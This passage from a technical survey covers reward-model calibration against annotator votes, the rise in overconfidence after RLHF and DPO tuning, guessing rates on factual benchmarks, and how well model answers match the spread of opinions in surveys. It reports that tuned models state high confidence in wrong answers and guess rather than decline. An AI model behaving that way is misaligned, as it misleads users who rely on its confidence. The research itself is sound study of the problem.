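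When every preference pair has the same number of votes, SMECE is the same as ordinary ECE calculated on the individual votes, because averaging the vote shares in a bin gives the same result as pooling the bin's votes and calculating one share. It is important to keep the individual votes, but a tester who has them can use either formula.

The choice of label can reverse a comparison between models. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained one model on ChaosNLI's majority labels and another on its vote shares. Measured against the majority labels, the majority-trained model had the lower ECE, at 0.036 compared with 0.098. Measured against the vote shares, on a binned measure similar to SMECE, the model trained on vote shares did better, with 0.031 compared with 0.090. Their accuracies were almost the same, at 77% and 78%.

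Binned measures still let errors on different pairs cancel. Suppose annotators split 90–10 on half of the pairs and 60–40 on the other half:

| Predictions for the majority's answer | ECE against the majority | SMECE | Average distribution error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% for every pair | 0.25 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 100% for every pair | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The flat 75% model has a perfect SMECE because its errors cancel out: it is 15 points too low on the clear pairs and 15 points too high on the close ones. The distribution error and the average squared gap between prediction and vote share both reveal these errors. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses the squared gap to define pairwise calibration.

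Kohli splits the squared gap into three parts:

average squared gap = calibration error − resolution + variance of the vote shares

Resolution is the variance of the average vote share across bins. It measures how well the predictions separate clear items from divisive ones. The flat model's calibration error and resolution are both 0, so its squared gap is the full variance of the vote shares, 0.0225 (0.15 squared).

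### When ordinary ECE is the right measure

*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) distinguishes two meanings of a predicted probability: the chance that the model is right, and the share of people who would give that answer. Ordinary ECE suits the first meaning. If a model assigns 90% confidence to each of many historical dates, it should get 90% of them right, regardless of how many annotators believe those dates are wrong.

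Ordinary ECE also suits the second meaning if the labels are individual choices and the tester only wants to know whether predictions match them on average. *RewardUQ* (2026) uses ECE this way for preference models, with observed frequencies in place of the unknown true preference probabilities.

Even when there is one right answer, annotators can get it wrong. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) corrects for this using each annotator's error rates. Suppose a model has 90% confidence in its answers and 90% of them are right, but annotators misjudge one answer in ten, whether it is right or wrong. They will mark 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the answers as right, so the model looks 8 points overconfident. Reversing the annotators' errors recovers the true rate:

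(0.82 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.10) = 0.90

This correction would be a mistake for the egg question, because liking a runny yolk is not an error.

### Noise from few votes

Comparing predictions with votes pair by pair prevents errors from cancelling, but a handful of votes gives only a rough estimate of what the population thinks. Suppose a share p of the population prefers an answer, a model predicts q, and v is the share among n randomly drawn annotators. The annotators' share varies around p with a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and the prediction doesn't depend on who happened to be drawn. Therefore

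expected value of (q − v)² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)/n

A perfect predictor, with q equal to p, still shows the second term. Halpern and colleagues prove the same result for the average over a whole dataset. For an evenly divided pair, the noise is:

| Votes per pair | Squared error of a perfect predictor | Typical gap (square root) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 50 points |
| 2 | 0.125 | 35 points |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 25 points |
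| 10 | 0.025 | 16 points |
| 25 | 0.01 | 10 points |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 5 points |

*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that the Brier score usually stays above zero even when calibration is perfect, and the row for one vote shows why. If annotators split 80–20 on half of all pairs and 60–40 on the rest, the lowest expected Brier score any model can achieve is (0.16 + 0.24)/2 = 0.20.

With at least two votes per pair, a tester can estimate the noise from the votes themselves and subtract it:

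corrected squared error = (q − v)² − v(1 − v)/(n − 1)

The correction divides by n − 1 rather than n because small samples tend to look more unanimous than the population. If the population is evenly divided on a pair, for example, four annotators will all agree one time in eight. If the model correctly predicts 50%, the corrected error is 0.25 for a unanimous vote, 0 for a 3–1 vote and −0.083 for a 2–2 vote. The average of these errors, weighted by how often each vote occurs, is exactly zero. A negative error for a single pair isn't meaningful, so only the average over many pairs is useful.

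Estimates of disagreement have a similar bias. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) codes votes as +1 and −1 and shows that a simple estimate of lasting disagreement is too low by (1 − μ²)/n, where μ is the population's average vote. This bias equals four times p(1 − p)/n, and the unbiased correction again needs at least two votes per item.

If a dataset gives only majority labels, no correction is possible. If it gives the average squared error and the number of votes per pair, n, but not the votes, readers can still set limits on the true error. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, noise adds at most 1/(4n) to the measured error. With four votes per pair, a measured error of 0.09 therefore means a true error between 0.0275 and 0.09, apart from chance variation across the test pairs. With one vote per pair, the noise limit is 0.25, which is too high to be useful.

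The distribution error has no equally simple correction. Even a perfect prediction on an evenly divided pair has an average error of 0.19 with four votes and 0.04 with 100. ChaosNLI has 100 votes per item, so sampling noise explains only a small part of RoBERTa's errors of 0.22 to 0.26 on it.

Preferences are hardest to measure for small groups. If ten people judge a pair and one in five belongs to a particular group, that group supplies about two votes. When the group is evenly divided, the share of its votes for either response is typically off by 35 points. Estimating that share to within 10 points, 19 times out of 20, takes about 96 votes from the group. Without quotas, that means recruiting about 480 annotators for one pair.

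An average over many pairs requires far fewer votes on each pair. Two votes from each group on each pair are enough for the corrected squared error, and one is enough for ECE, provided the group judges many pairs.

Studies differ on how many votes per item are enough, depending on the purpose. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that estimates of how far group membership explains polarised ratings improved little beyond about 20 annotators per item. Kohli found that models trained on ChaosNLI got most of the improvement in matching vote shares with ten votes per item, but needed 20 to 50 to get most of the improvement in identifying which items divide people.

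### Datasets with repeated votes

Few public preference datasets contain several people's votes on the same pair:

| Dataset | Size of the part with repeated votes | Votes per pair | Who voted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 10,461 pairs | 4 | Two experts and two crowdworkers |
| HelpSteer2 | About 12,000 pairs | 3 to 5 | Human annotators |
| Reddit TL;DR (summaries) | 3,217 pairs | 7.6 on average | Human annotators |
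| MT-Bench | 292 comparisons judged by both groups | 2 or more | The benchmark's authors and recruited experts |
| Community Alignment | 2,582 prompts with four answers each | 10 or more | Annotators from five countries |

PRISM and PersonalLLM are unsuitable because neither has repeated human votes. PRISM assigned one person to each conversation, and PersonalLLM's ten scores for each answer come from models.

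HelpSteer2's processed labels understate disagreement. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes keeping the three most similar votes on each pair and discarding the pair if those three differ by more than two points. For example, votes of −3, −1, 2 and 3 are reduced to −1, 2 and 3, and the pair is dropped because those votes span four points. This raised agreement to a level researchers call strong, partly by removing the pairs on which people disagreed most. A calibration test should use the votes from before this step.

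Measuring calibration also requires deciding how to count ties. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that 26% of MultiPref's votes are ties, after very long texts are removed. Leaving ties out makes annotators look more firmly divided than they are, while counting each tie as half a vote for each answer keeps it in the vote share.

MultiPref also shows how little four votes per pair can establish about a difference between groups. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. Experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners in 9.2% of them. Chance alone could produce that figure. If all four people came from one population that split 82–18 on every pair, the experts and crowdworkers would still choose opposite winners in about 9% of the pairs on which each group agreed internally.

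Better evidence of a real difference comes from three language models that Jha used as judges. All three agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts', by 4 to 7 percentage points. Jha couldn't establish why.

### Why accuracy misses miscalibration

Developers often compare preference models by accuracy or by best-of-n tests, in which a language model writes n answers and the preference model picks the one with the highest score. Both results depend only on the order of the scores. Any increasing transformation of the scores preserves that order, so it can change the model's probabilities without changing either result.

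For example, suppose a calibrated preference model gives four answers scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.3. Cubing every score leaves the order unchanged:

| | Original scores | Cubed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Answer picked by best-of-4 | The fourth | The fourth |
| Chance that the fourth answer beats the third | 60% | 81% |
| Chance that the second answer beats the first | 57% | 52% |

The cubed scores are overconfident about the best two answers and underconfident about the worst two, but every accuracy and best-of-n result stays the same.

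More accurate preference models tend to be better calibrated. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) tested models on RewardBench 2, which asks them to pick the best of four answers. They converted the scores to probabilities with the Plackett–Luce formula, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options. Each answer's probability is its e^score divided by the sum of e^score for all the answers. Calibration correlated strongly with the overall benchmark score, though the link was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Because the benchmark designates a best answer, the result doesn't show how well the models predict the split in votes when annotators disagree.

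A low ECE can also describe a model's rescaled scores rather than the scores a developer will use. *WildReward* (2026) reports an ECE of 2.76% for its preference model, measured on half of the test data after the researchers used the other half to fit a curve that converts score differences into probabilities. This result shows that larger score differences go with more reliable choices, but not that the original scores give calibrated probabilities under the Bradley–Terry formula. Tuning uses the original scores unless the developer rescales them too.

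### A practical procedure

Researchers begin a calibration test by deciding whose preferences the model should predict. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, by Xu, Santosh and Plank, recommends setting recruitment quotas for groups within that population and recording annotators' backgrounds, so that researchers can correct the mix of annotators later. It cites an analysis that found developers of major models almost stopped reporting such details after 2022. The instructions given to annotators also matter. Zhang and colleagues told Community Alignment's annotators to follow their own opinions instead of an external rubric, and the same people might have voted differently with a rubric.

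The next step is to collect votes from several people on the same pairs. With a limited budget, a sensible design is to collect two votes per group on many pairs, to compute the corrected averages, and several dozen on a small set, to examine individual pairs more closely. Asking some annotators to judge the same pair again later would help separate lasting differences between people from preferences that waver.

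The measure should fit the purpose. SMECE, or ECE on individual votes, shows whether predictions are too extreme on average, and a reliability diagram shows at which predicted probabilities this happens. The corrected squared error shows how far predictions are from the vote shares of individual pairs. The correlation between a model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement shows whether the model is less certain about divisive pairs.

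A model can improve on one of these measures while getting worse on another. Kohli tested label smoothing, which adds the same amount of uncertainty to every training label. At one setting, it lowered the binned error against vote shares from 0.090 to 0.050, but it also lowered the correlation with disagreement from 0.49 to 0.46. Training on the actual votes raised the correlation to 0.64.

Testers should report results for each group as well as for the whole pool. Baan and colleagues caution that one set of votes may contain subpopulations whose views differ from the overall split. Each result also needs a confidence interval that allows for the number of people, not just the number of votes. Suppose 20 members of a group cast 4,000 votes, and their individual rates of choosing the favoured answer have a standard deviation of 20 points. Treating the votes as independent gives a margin of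 error of about 1.5 points, but with only 20 people the real margin is about 9. Resampling whole annotators, with all their votes, produces an interval that accounts for the variation between them.

Finally, the test should include data unlike the training data. Baan and colleagues found that calibration was worse when they applied their model and its fitted temperature to sentences from a different source. For a preference model, a comparable test needs new kinds of prompts, annotators from outside the original pool, and answers written by the tuned language model. Those answers may score higher than any the original annotators voted on.

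## How preference training changes a model's confidence in its answers

Preference training can also change a language model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. Researchers measure both stated confidence and computed confidence, such as the probability a model gives to each of the four letters in a multiple-choice question.

### Before and after tuning

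*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) traces the concern to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which showed poor calibration after RLHF. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF had generally worsened the calibration of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2's computed confidence as well.

Tian and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence was often better calibrated than its computed confidence. On science questions, GPT-4's computed confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.219. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for four guesses with a probability for each, the ECE of the top guess was 0.056.

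Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, measured much larger changes on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test:

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

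Accuracy barely changed, so nearly all of the change is in confidence. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. By this calculation, the tuned Gemma-3-27B was about 96% confident on average and right 48% of the time.

These figures don't show whether preference training caused the damage, because Hu and colleagues use "instruction tuning" for all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. That includes both preference training and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers.

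The chat format may also contribute to the difference, because people usually test a tuned model as a conversation and a base model as plain text. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six tuned models both ways. Tuning alone raised ECE by 13 percentage points on average, and the chat format added less than 3. The total increase ranged from 5 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 36 for Gemma 3 4B.

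Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, come closer to isolating preference training. They put 22,267 factual questions to each stage of Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers published the model after every training step. The researchers took the average probability of the words in an answer as the model's confidence, and counted answers at 95% or above. From their counts one can work out how often such answers were wrong:

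| Stage | Answers with at least 95% confidence | Share of those that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.8% | 4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 14.4% | 8% |
| After DPO | 24.1% | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning with automatic checks | 28.5% | 13% |

A calibrated model would be wrong on at most 5% of these answers. The base model meets that limit and the later stages don't. Supervised fine-tuning doubled the error rate and DPO then raised it by almost half, so preference training made an existing problem worse. Huang and colleagues report that confident errors became 13.7 times as common from the first stage to the last. Roughly a factor of four comes from the model reaching 95% more often, and a factor of three from its being wrong more often when it does. (Some of their other figures need care. For Mistral 7B, one of their tables has tuning lower the model's accuracy and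 another has tuning raise it on both question sets.)

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning gave Qwen3-4B well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning on the same data degraded its calibration. The preference objective itself therefore seems to affect calibration, apart from any effect of the training examples.

### Higher scores for confident answers

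One proposed cause of overconfidence is a bias in the preference model. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of preferred and rejected answers from a standard benchmark and added a line to each answer stating a random confidence on a scale of 0 to 10. They scored each answer once with a high number (7 to 10) and once with a low one (0 to 3). Both a preference model and a DPO-tuned model used as one consistently gave the high-confidence version a higher score, even for answers that annotators had rejected.

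Tuning on such scores can make confident answers more common, and at no point does anything check whether they were right.

In Leng and colleagues' experiments, the stated confidence of Llama 3 8B had a lower ECE after ordinary RLHF than before in nine of twelve comparisons, although they write that ordinary RLHF worsened calibration. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, ECE fell from 0.21 to 0.17 while accuracy rose from 72% to 76%. Higher accuracy can offset the effect of higher confidence on ECE. For Mistral 7B, the changes in ECE were mostly small increases. The bias in preference models is well supported, but its effect on a tuned model's stated confidence is less clear than the effect of tuning on computed confidence.

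Preference models also penalise doubt expressed in words. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that every preference model tested scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it expressed uncertainty, though ideally the uncertain version would score higher. When the correct answer contained a hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined whether this penalty came from annotators' choices. They searched four preference datasets for phrases of certainty ("I'm sure") and doubt ("perhaps"). Phrases of doubt appeared in 5.0% of rejected texts and 4.5% of chosen ones. Phrases of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so annotators did not reward displays of confidence. They favoured plain statements, and in direct comparisons chose hedged texts 9% less often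 than plain ones.

A preference model trained on these datasets penalized hedging much more strongly than the annotators did. On questions about capital cities, it gave an average score of 4.0 to plain openings, which expressed neither doubt nor confidence, 0.8 to confident openings and −1.9 to hedged ones. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged openings corresponds to a probability of more than 99% that the plain one is preferred. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the scored replies stopped before naming a city, while the annotators compared whole texts. Those texts may have differed in quality, since writers may hedge more when they know less. Still, a slight human preference could become a strong one in the model's scores.

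Readers tend to treat plain statements as confident ones. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 Americans saw only the opening of each answer and decided whether to rely on the answer. They relied on answers with plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on those whose openings expressed certainty. If training on annotators' preferences removes a model's hedges, its answers will therefore seem confident to users even when they don't express certainty.

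### Probability concentrated on one option

The other proposed cause is the collapse onto one answer that the egg example illustrated, where a 60% preference became a 98% recommendation. Xiao and colleagues define preference collapse as a tuned model favouring the chosen answer y_w over the rejected answer y_l by more than people do:

π(y_w) / (π(y_w) + π(y_l)) > share of people who prefer y_w

Here π is the tuned model's probability for an answer. Xiao and colleagues argue that this tendency carries over to factual questions, so that the model puts nearly all its probability on one of the four answer letters, whether or not that answer is correct.

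Suppose a base model assigns probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% to a question's four options, and its first choice is right 40% of the time on questions like this. If tuning triples the differences between the options' log probabilities, the probabilities become 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%. The model still picks the same answer and is still right 40% of the time, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rises from zero to 0.24. Hu and colleagues found a shift in the same direction on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where average confidence rose from around 40% in base models to over 90% in tuned ones.

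Huang and colleagues point out that DPO's loss function encourages this. For a pair with one label, the loss is −log σ(m), where σ is the Bradley–Terry curve and m is the margin between the two answers. The loss falls from 0.127 at a margin of 2 to 0.018 at a margin of 4 but never reaches zero, so widening the margin always lowers it further. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the model more extreme, even when the model can't distinguish the true answer from the false one.

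To see what happens when training goes on too long, the researchers ran DPO on a tuned Mistral 7B for ten passes over the same preference pairs. Between the first pass and the eighth, confident errors rose from 1,630 to 2,409, ECE rose from 0.28 to 0.39, and accuracy fell from 48% to 44%. Developers would normally stop much earlier. But because only the amount of preference training changed, this is better evidence that the training caused these effects than a comparison of finished models would be.

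### Repairs and their costs

Leng and colleagues tried two ways of correcting the reward. The first retrains the preference model on answers with random confidence numbers, teaching it to favour high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The second leaves the preference model alone and adjusts its scores during tuning:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − running average) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

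The score r is based on the answer without its confidence line. High stated confidence raises the reward only when the answer scores above the running average. Suppose that average is 1. If an answer scores 2, stating 90% confidence raises its reward to 2.8, and stating 10% lowers it to 1.2. If an answer scores 0, its reward is −0.8 at 90% confidence and 0.8 at 10%.

On CommonsenseQA, ECE for Llama 3 8B was 0.17 with ordinary RLHF, 0.12 with the retrained preference model and 0.05 with the adjusted reward. Accuracy stayed at about 77%, and scores on a test of open-ended requests fell slightly. However, the adjusted reward mostly lowered confidence in right and wrong answers alike. The model still stated higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one only about 58% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The method also relies on the preference model's scores rather than on whether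 answers are correct, so it penalizes confidence in answers that annotators wrongly dislike.

Xiao and colleagues fine-tune the model after preference training, using 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers. For three DPO-tuned models, this reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from between 0.16 and 0.20 to between 0.02 and 0.07, with slightly higher accuracy. Temperature scaling reduced it to between 0.07 and 0.11. On questions from a different source, fine-tuning kept its advantage for two of the models but not for Tülu. GPT-4 preferred the answers given after fine-tuning to those given before it in 47% to 62% of cases, depending on the model, so most of the benefit of preference training seems to remain. A variant that also trains on the text of the questions raised Tülu's accuracy from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was 0.09 instead of 0.02. The method needs labelled questions,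 and the researchers tested it only on multiple choice.

Merging a base model with its tuned version requires both sets of internal weights but no further training. Hu and colleagues averaged the two sets. For Llama 3.1 8B on GPQA, a mixture with 70% of the tuned model had an ECE of 0.07 and an accuracy of 33%, compared with 0.32 and 29% for the tuned model alone. For the larger Gemma models, the best mixture gained more than 4 points of accuracy on MMLU-Pro. As the base model's share grows, however, the merged model follows instructions less well and produces more toxic text.

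Huang and colleagues capped the DPO margin, with a lower cap where the starting model is uncertain. After eight training passes, the model made 35% fewer confident errors than with ordinary DPO, and accuracy held at 48%. After one pass, it made only 2% fewer. ECE still rose with the cap, but more slowly, reaching 0.36 after ten passes compared with 0.41 without it.

Users without access to a model's weights can improve its calibration by changing how they ask. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuned models give higher confidence to an answer presented as their own than to the same answer presented as the user's. Moving the answer into the user's message lowered ECE by 10 to 26 points on average, depending on how the researchers elicited the confidence. This requires one extra query. When the answer was presented as the model's own, stated percentages had an ECE between 0.41 and 0.71,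 far worse than Tian and colleagues found for GPT-4. This is partly because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options in turn, and a model that gives a high percentage to each is wrong about three of them.

### Whether the annotator pool matters

Much of the damage to calibration does not depend on human annotators' preferences. DPO harmed calibration in the Qwen3-4B comparison even though the chosen answers were the correct labels and the rejected ones were random wrong labels or blanks. The preference pairs in Huang and colleagues' ten-pass experiment came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model supplies the judgements. Confident errors also rose in the last stage of Tülu 3, which used automatic checks. Replacing a narrow pool of annotators with a representative one would not remove these causes.

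The choice of annotators could still matter in at least two ways. First, some annotators may dislike hedging less than others. Zhou and colleagues point out that people hedge differently across languages and cultures, and that their evidence covers only English text and, in the reliance experiments, only Americans. Annotators who regard "I may be wrong, but" as ordinary courtesy might not reject answers that include it, and a preference model trained on their choices might penalise it less.

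The number of votes per pair could also matter. The DPO margin grows without limit because each pair has a single label. If the developer instead keeps several people's votes, the loss is lowest when the model's predicted preference probability equals the vote share, so disagreement among voters would limit the margin. None of these experiments tested whether this improves confidence on questions of fact.

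Languages offer an indirect test, because some have far less preference data than English. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) summarises earlier studies that found worse calibration in languages with little digital text, in languages structurally distant from English, and outside English generally. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) gives averages for multiple-choice questions:

| Model | Languages | Accuracy | ECE |
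|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | High-resource | 47% | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 | Low-resource | 36% | 0.23 |
| Aya | High-resource | 52% | 0.24 |
| Aya | Low-resource | 38% | 0.30 |

The difference in expected calibration error (ECE) is about 1 point for Llama 3 and 5 points for Aya, which is small compared with the differences in accuracy. These averages cover whole languages, so they don't measure differences between dialects. A speaker of Nigerian English, for example, might get worse-calibrated answers than the average for English suggests.

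A calibration gap between languages doesn't show that preference data is the cause. A language that is scarce in preference data is usually also scarce in the text the base model learned from, and either shortage could cause the gap. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) examines models fine-tuned to output probabilities for decisions, and attributes their multilingual failures to both the base model and later training. A small amount of multilingual training data reduced these failures, but the base model limited how far they could fall. The later training was not preference training, so the result shows that both stages can contribute to a gap but doesn't measure what annotators contribute.

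None of these studies trains the same model on choices from different pools of people and then compares calibration, so it is unknown whether a more representative pool would improve it. Community Alignment could be used to test this. A researcher could tune one copy of a base model on American choices and another on the same number of Brazilian or Indian choices, then ask both the same factual questions in several languages. Comparing each copy with the base model in each language would separate the effect of the pool from gaps the base model already had.

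### How often current models guess

Measuring a model before and after preference training requires both versions, so most such measurements come from open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters. For the leading commercial models, the most widely reported figures concern guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions that a model may decline to answer. The current version has 3,000, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis' guide to its benchmarks. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of questions a model answers wrongly divided by the number it doesn't answer correctly.

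In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. A month earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Leading models differ so much in this rate that frequent guessing can't be an inevitable result of making a model capable.

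Scoring rules are one incentive to guess. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right improves a model's expected score. Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and avoiding guesses separately in its overall index, and gives accuracy twice as much weight.

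Jackson and colleagues describe their test as measuring "knowledge calibration", but the guessing rate contains no confidence to compare with the outcomes. A model that answers every question and attaches an accurate probability to each answer is perfectly calibrated, and its guessing rate is 100%. A model that declines every question has a rate of 0%. The rate also leaves out correct answers, which distorts comparisons between strong and weak models. Suppose two models each face 100 questions:

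| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 90 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 8% |
| Weak model | 20 | 16 | 64 | 20% | 44% |

The weak model has the better guessing rate, but its answers are more than five times as likely to mislead a user. In Artificial Analysis' late-2026 results, *All evaluations*, the small model LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest guessing rate. To measure calibration on the same questions, a tester would have to collect a probability with every answer, including answers a model would otherwise decline to give.

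## How well preference models and outputs match the spread of human views

Many of the questions people ask a model have no correct answer, so a tester can't check the model's confidence against the truth. A tester can still check distributional match, or whether the model's answers spread over the options in the way people's answers do. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as

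P_model(y | x, g) ≈ P_people(y | x, g)

where x is the question, y an answer, and g the population or group that the model should resemble. The shares on the right come from surveys or ratings, so they are estimates. A good match doesn't always mean variety, either. If nearly everyone gives the same answer, the model should too.

### Measuring the distance

The Pew Research Center asked Americans what priority the federal government should give to increasing education spending to improve life for future generations. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) uses this question as an example. In round numbers, 54% of respondents called it a top priority, 34% called it important but not a top priority, 8% called it a lower priority, and 4% said it should not be done.

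The total variation distance, which Baan and colleagues used for vote shares, is here the share of the model's answers that would have to change. It treats every change alike, although "top priority" is much closer to "important" than to "should not be done". For ordered answers, researchers often use the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the share that has to move by the number of steps it moves. With evenly spaced answers, this is

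W = Σ |model's cumulative share − people's cumulative share|

where the cumulative share at each answer includes that answer and all those before it.

Answers such as favourite foods have no order, so steps between them mean nothing. A common choice there is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares both distributions with their average:

JS = √(½ × KL(model ‖ average) + ½ × KL(people ‖ average))

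KL divergence also measures drift during tuning. With base-2 logarithms, the distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

Here are four invented models that answer the education question, with all three distances calculated for comparison:

| Model's answers, from "top priority" to "should not be done" | Total variation | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon |
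|---|---|---|---|
| 74%, 14%, 8%, 4% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 34%, 34%, 8%, 24% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 25% each | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.37 |

The first two models each misplace 20% of their answers, but the second misplaces them by three steps instead of one, which triples the Wasserstein distance. The choice of distance can also reverse a ranking. A model that always answers "top priority" is closer to Americans' answers than a model that answers at random when measured by Wasserstein, but further away when measured by Jensen–Shannon.

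Researchers often convert a distance into an alignment score, where 1 is a perfect match. For the Wasserstein distance W and N answer options, the score is 1 − W/(N − 1). The model that answers at random then scores 1 − 0.88/3 = 0.71, so a score of 0.8 is only 0.09 better than random.

### Three ways to read a model's distribution

People's answers come from a survey, but a model's distribution depends on how the tester obtains it. The tester can read the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D as its next token, sample many answers and count them, or ask the model what percentage of people would choose each answer.

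*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared these methods on five models. In the first test, the prompt told the model how often a biased coin should come up heads. The model's token probabilities were far from that rate, but the results were much closer when it wrote out 30 flips in a row or stated the percentages.

The same happened with real opinions. The researchers asked models to answer as particular groups would, on American and international survey questions and on which books people would like to read. The average total variation distances were:

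| Method | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Model states the percentages | 0.229 | 0.244 |
| Model writes 30 answers in a row | 0.278 | 0.328 |
| Token probabilities | 0.550 | 0.495 |
| Equal shares for every answer | 0.363 | 0.363 |

GPT-4's stated percentages are clearly closer to the spread of human answers than giving every answer an equal share would be. Its token probabilities are much further off than equal shares, because they put nearly all the weight on one or two answers. The 30-answer method is at a disadvantage because even 30 random draws from the true distribution would be off by 0.115 on average.

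Meister and colleagues conclude that token probabilities underestimate how well models can represent a group. That is right if the aim is to measure how accurately a model can describe people's opinions. But someone who asks a question gets one answer sampled from those probabilities, and asking again in fresh conversations only samples from them again. A model can correctly report that a third of Americans consider education spending important but not a top priority, and still almost never give that answer itself.

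The stated percentages aren't very accurate either. On the American survey and book questions, GPT-4's were an average distance of 0.204 from the groups' actual answers, compared with 0.250 for crowdworkers who guessed how the groups would answer. Meister and colleagues don't find this encouraging, because people are known to be poor at guessing their political opponents' opinions.

### An audit of seven preference models

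A preference model produces only scores, so a tester has to convert them into a distribution. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, did this for seven open preference models, mostly from 2023. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and the Plackett–Luce formula converted the scores into a percentage share for each answer.

Elle compared these shares with people's answers in two datasets. The audit used 493 questions from OpinionQA, which contains Pew surveys of Americans, and 60 groups defined by traits such as income, religion and party. PRISM supplied another 60 groups. Elle used the Wasserstein distance for OpinionQA, where answers have an order, and the Jensen–Shannon distance for PRISM, where they don't.

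On PRISM, alignment with all respondents combined ranged from 0.73 for Beaver to 0.93 for the larger of two Pythia models. The score depended much more on the preference model than on the group of respondents.

These figures are hard to interpret. The conversion from scores to shares depends on the scale of the scores, so a preference model whose scores hardly differ gives every answer a similar share, and on some questions that alone produces fairly high alignment. Some of the gap between Beaver and Pythia could therefore come from the size of their score differences rather than from which answers they favor. Also, only one person rated each PRISM conversation, so a single prompt rarely has a spread of human views to compare with.

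The ordering of the groups was more consistent across models. Elle ranked the OpinionQA groups by how closely each preference model matched them, then compared the rankings. The average rank correlation was 0.67, where 1 means every model ranked the groups identically. Agreement was strongest for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and almost absent for citizens and non-citizens (0.05). Agreement was weaker on PRISM, from 0.08 to 0.66 depending on the trait. The models matched Southerners and people with less formal education best. They matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views less closely.

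Elle interprets this as a shared social bias. A less worrying explanation could account for part of it. If a preference model spreads its shares too evenly, it will be closest to the most divided groups, whatever their opinions. A model that gives equal shares to four answers has an alignment of 0.71 with the Americans in the education example, but would have 0.93 with a group split 30–30–20–20. People with strong ideological or religious commitments may answer more uniformly than others, and would then rank low for every such model.

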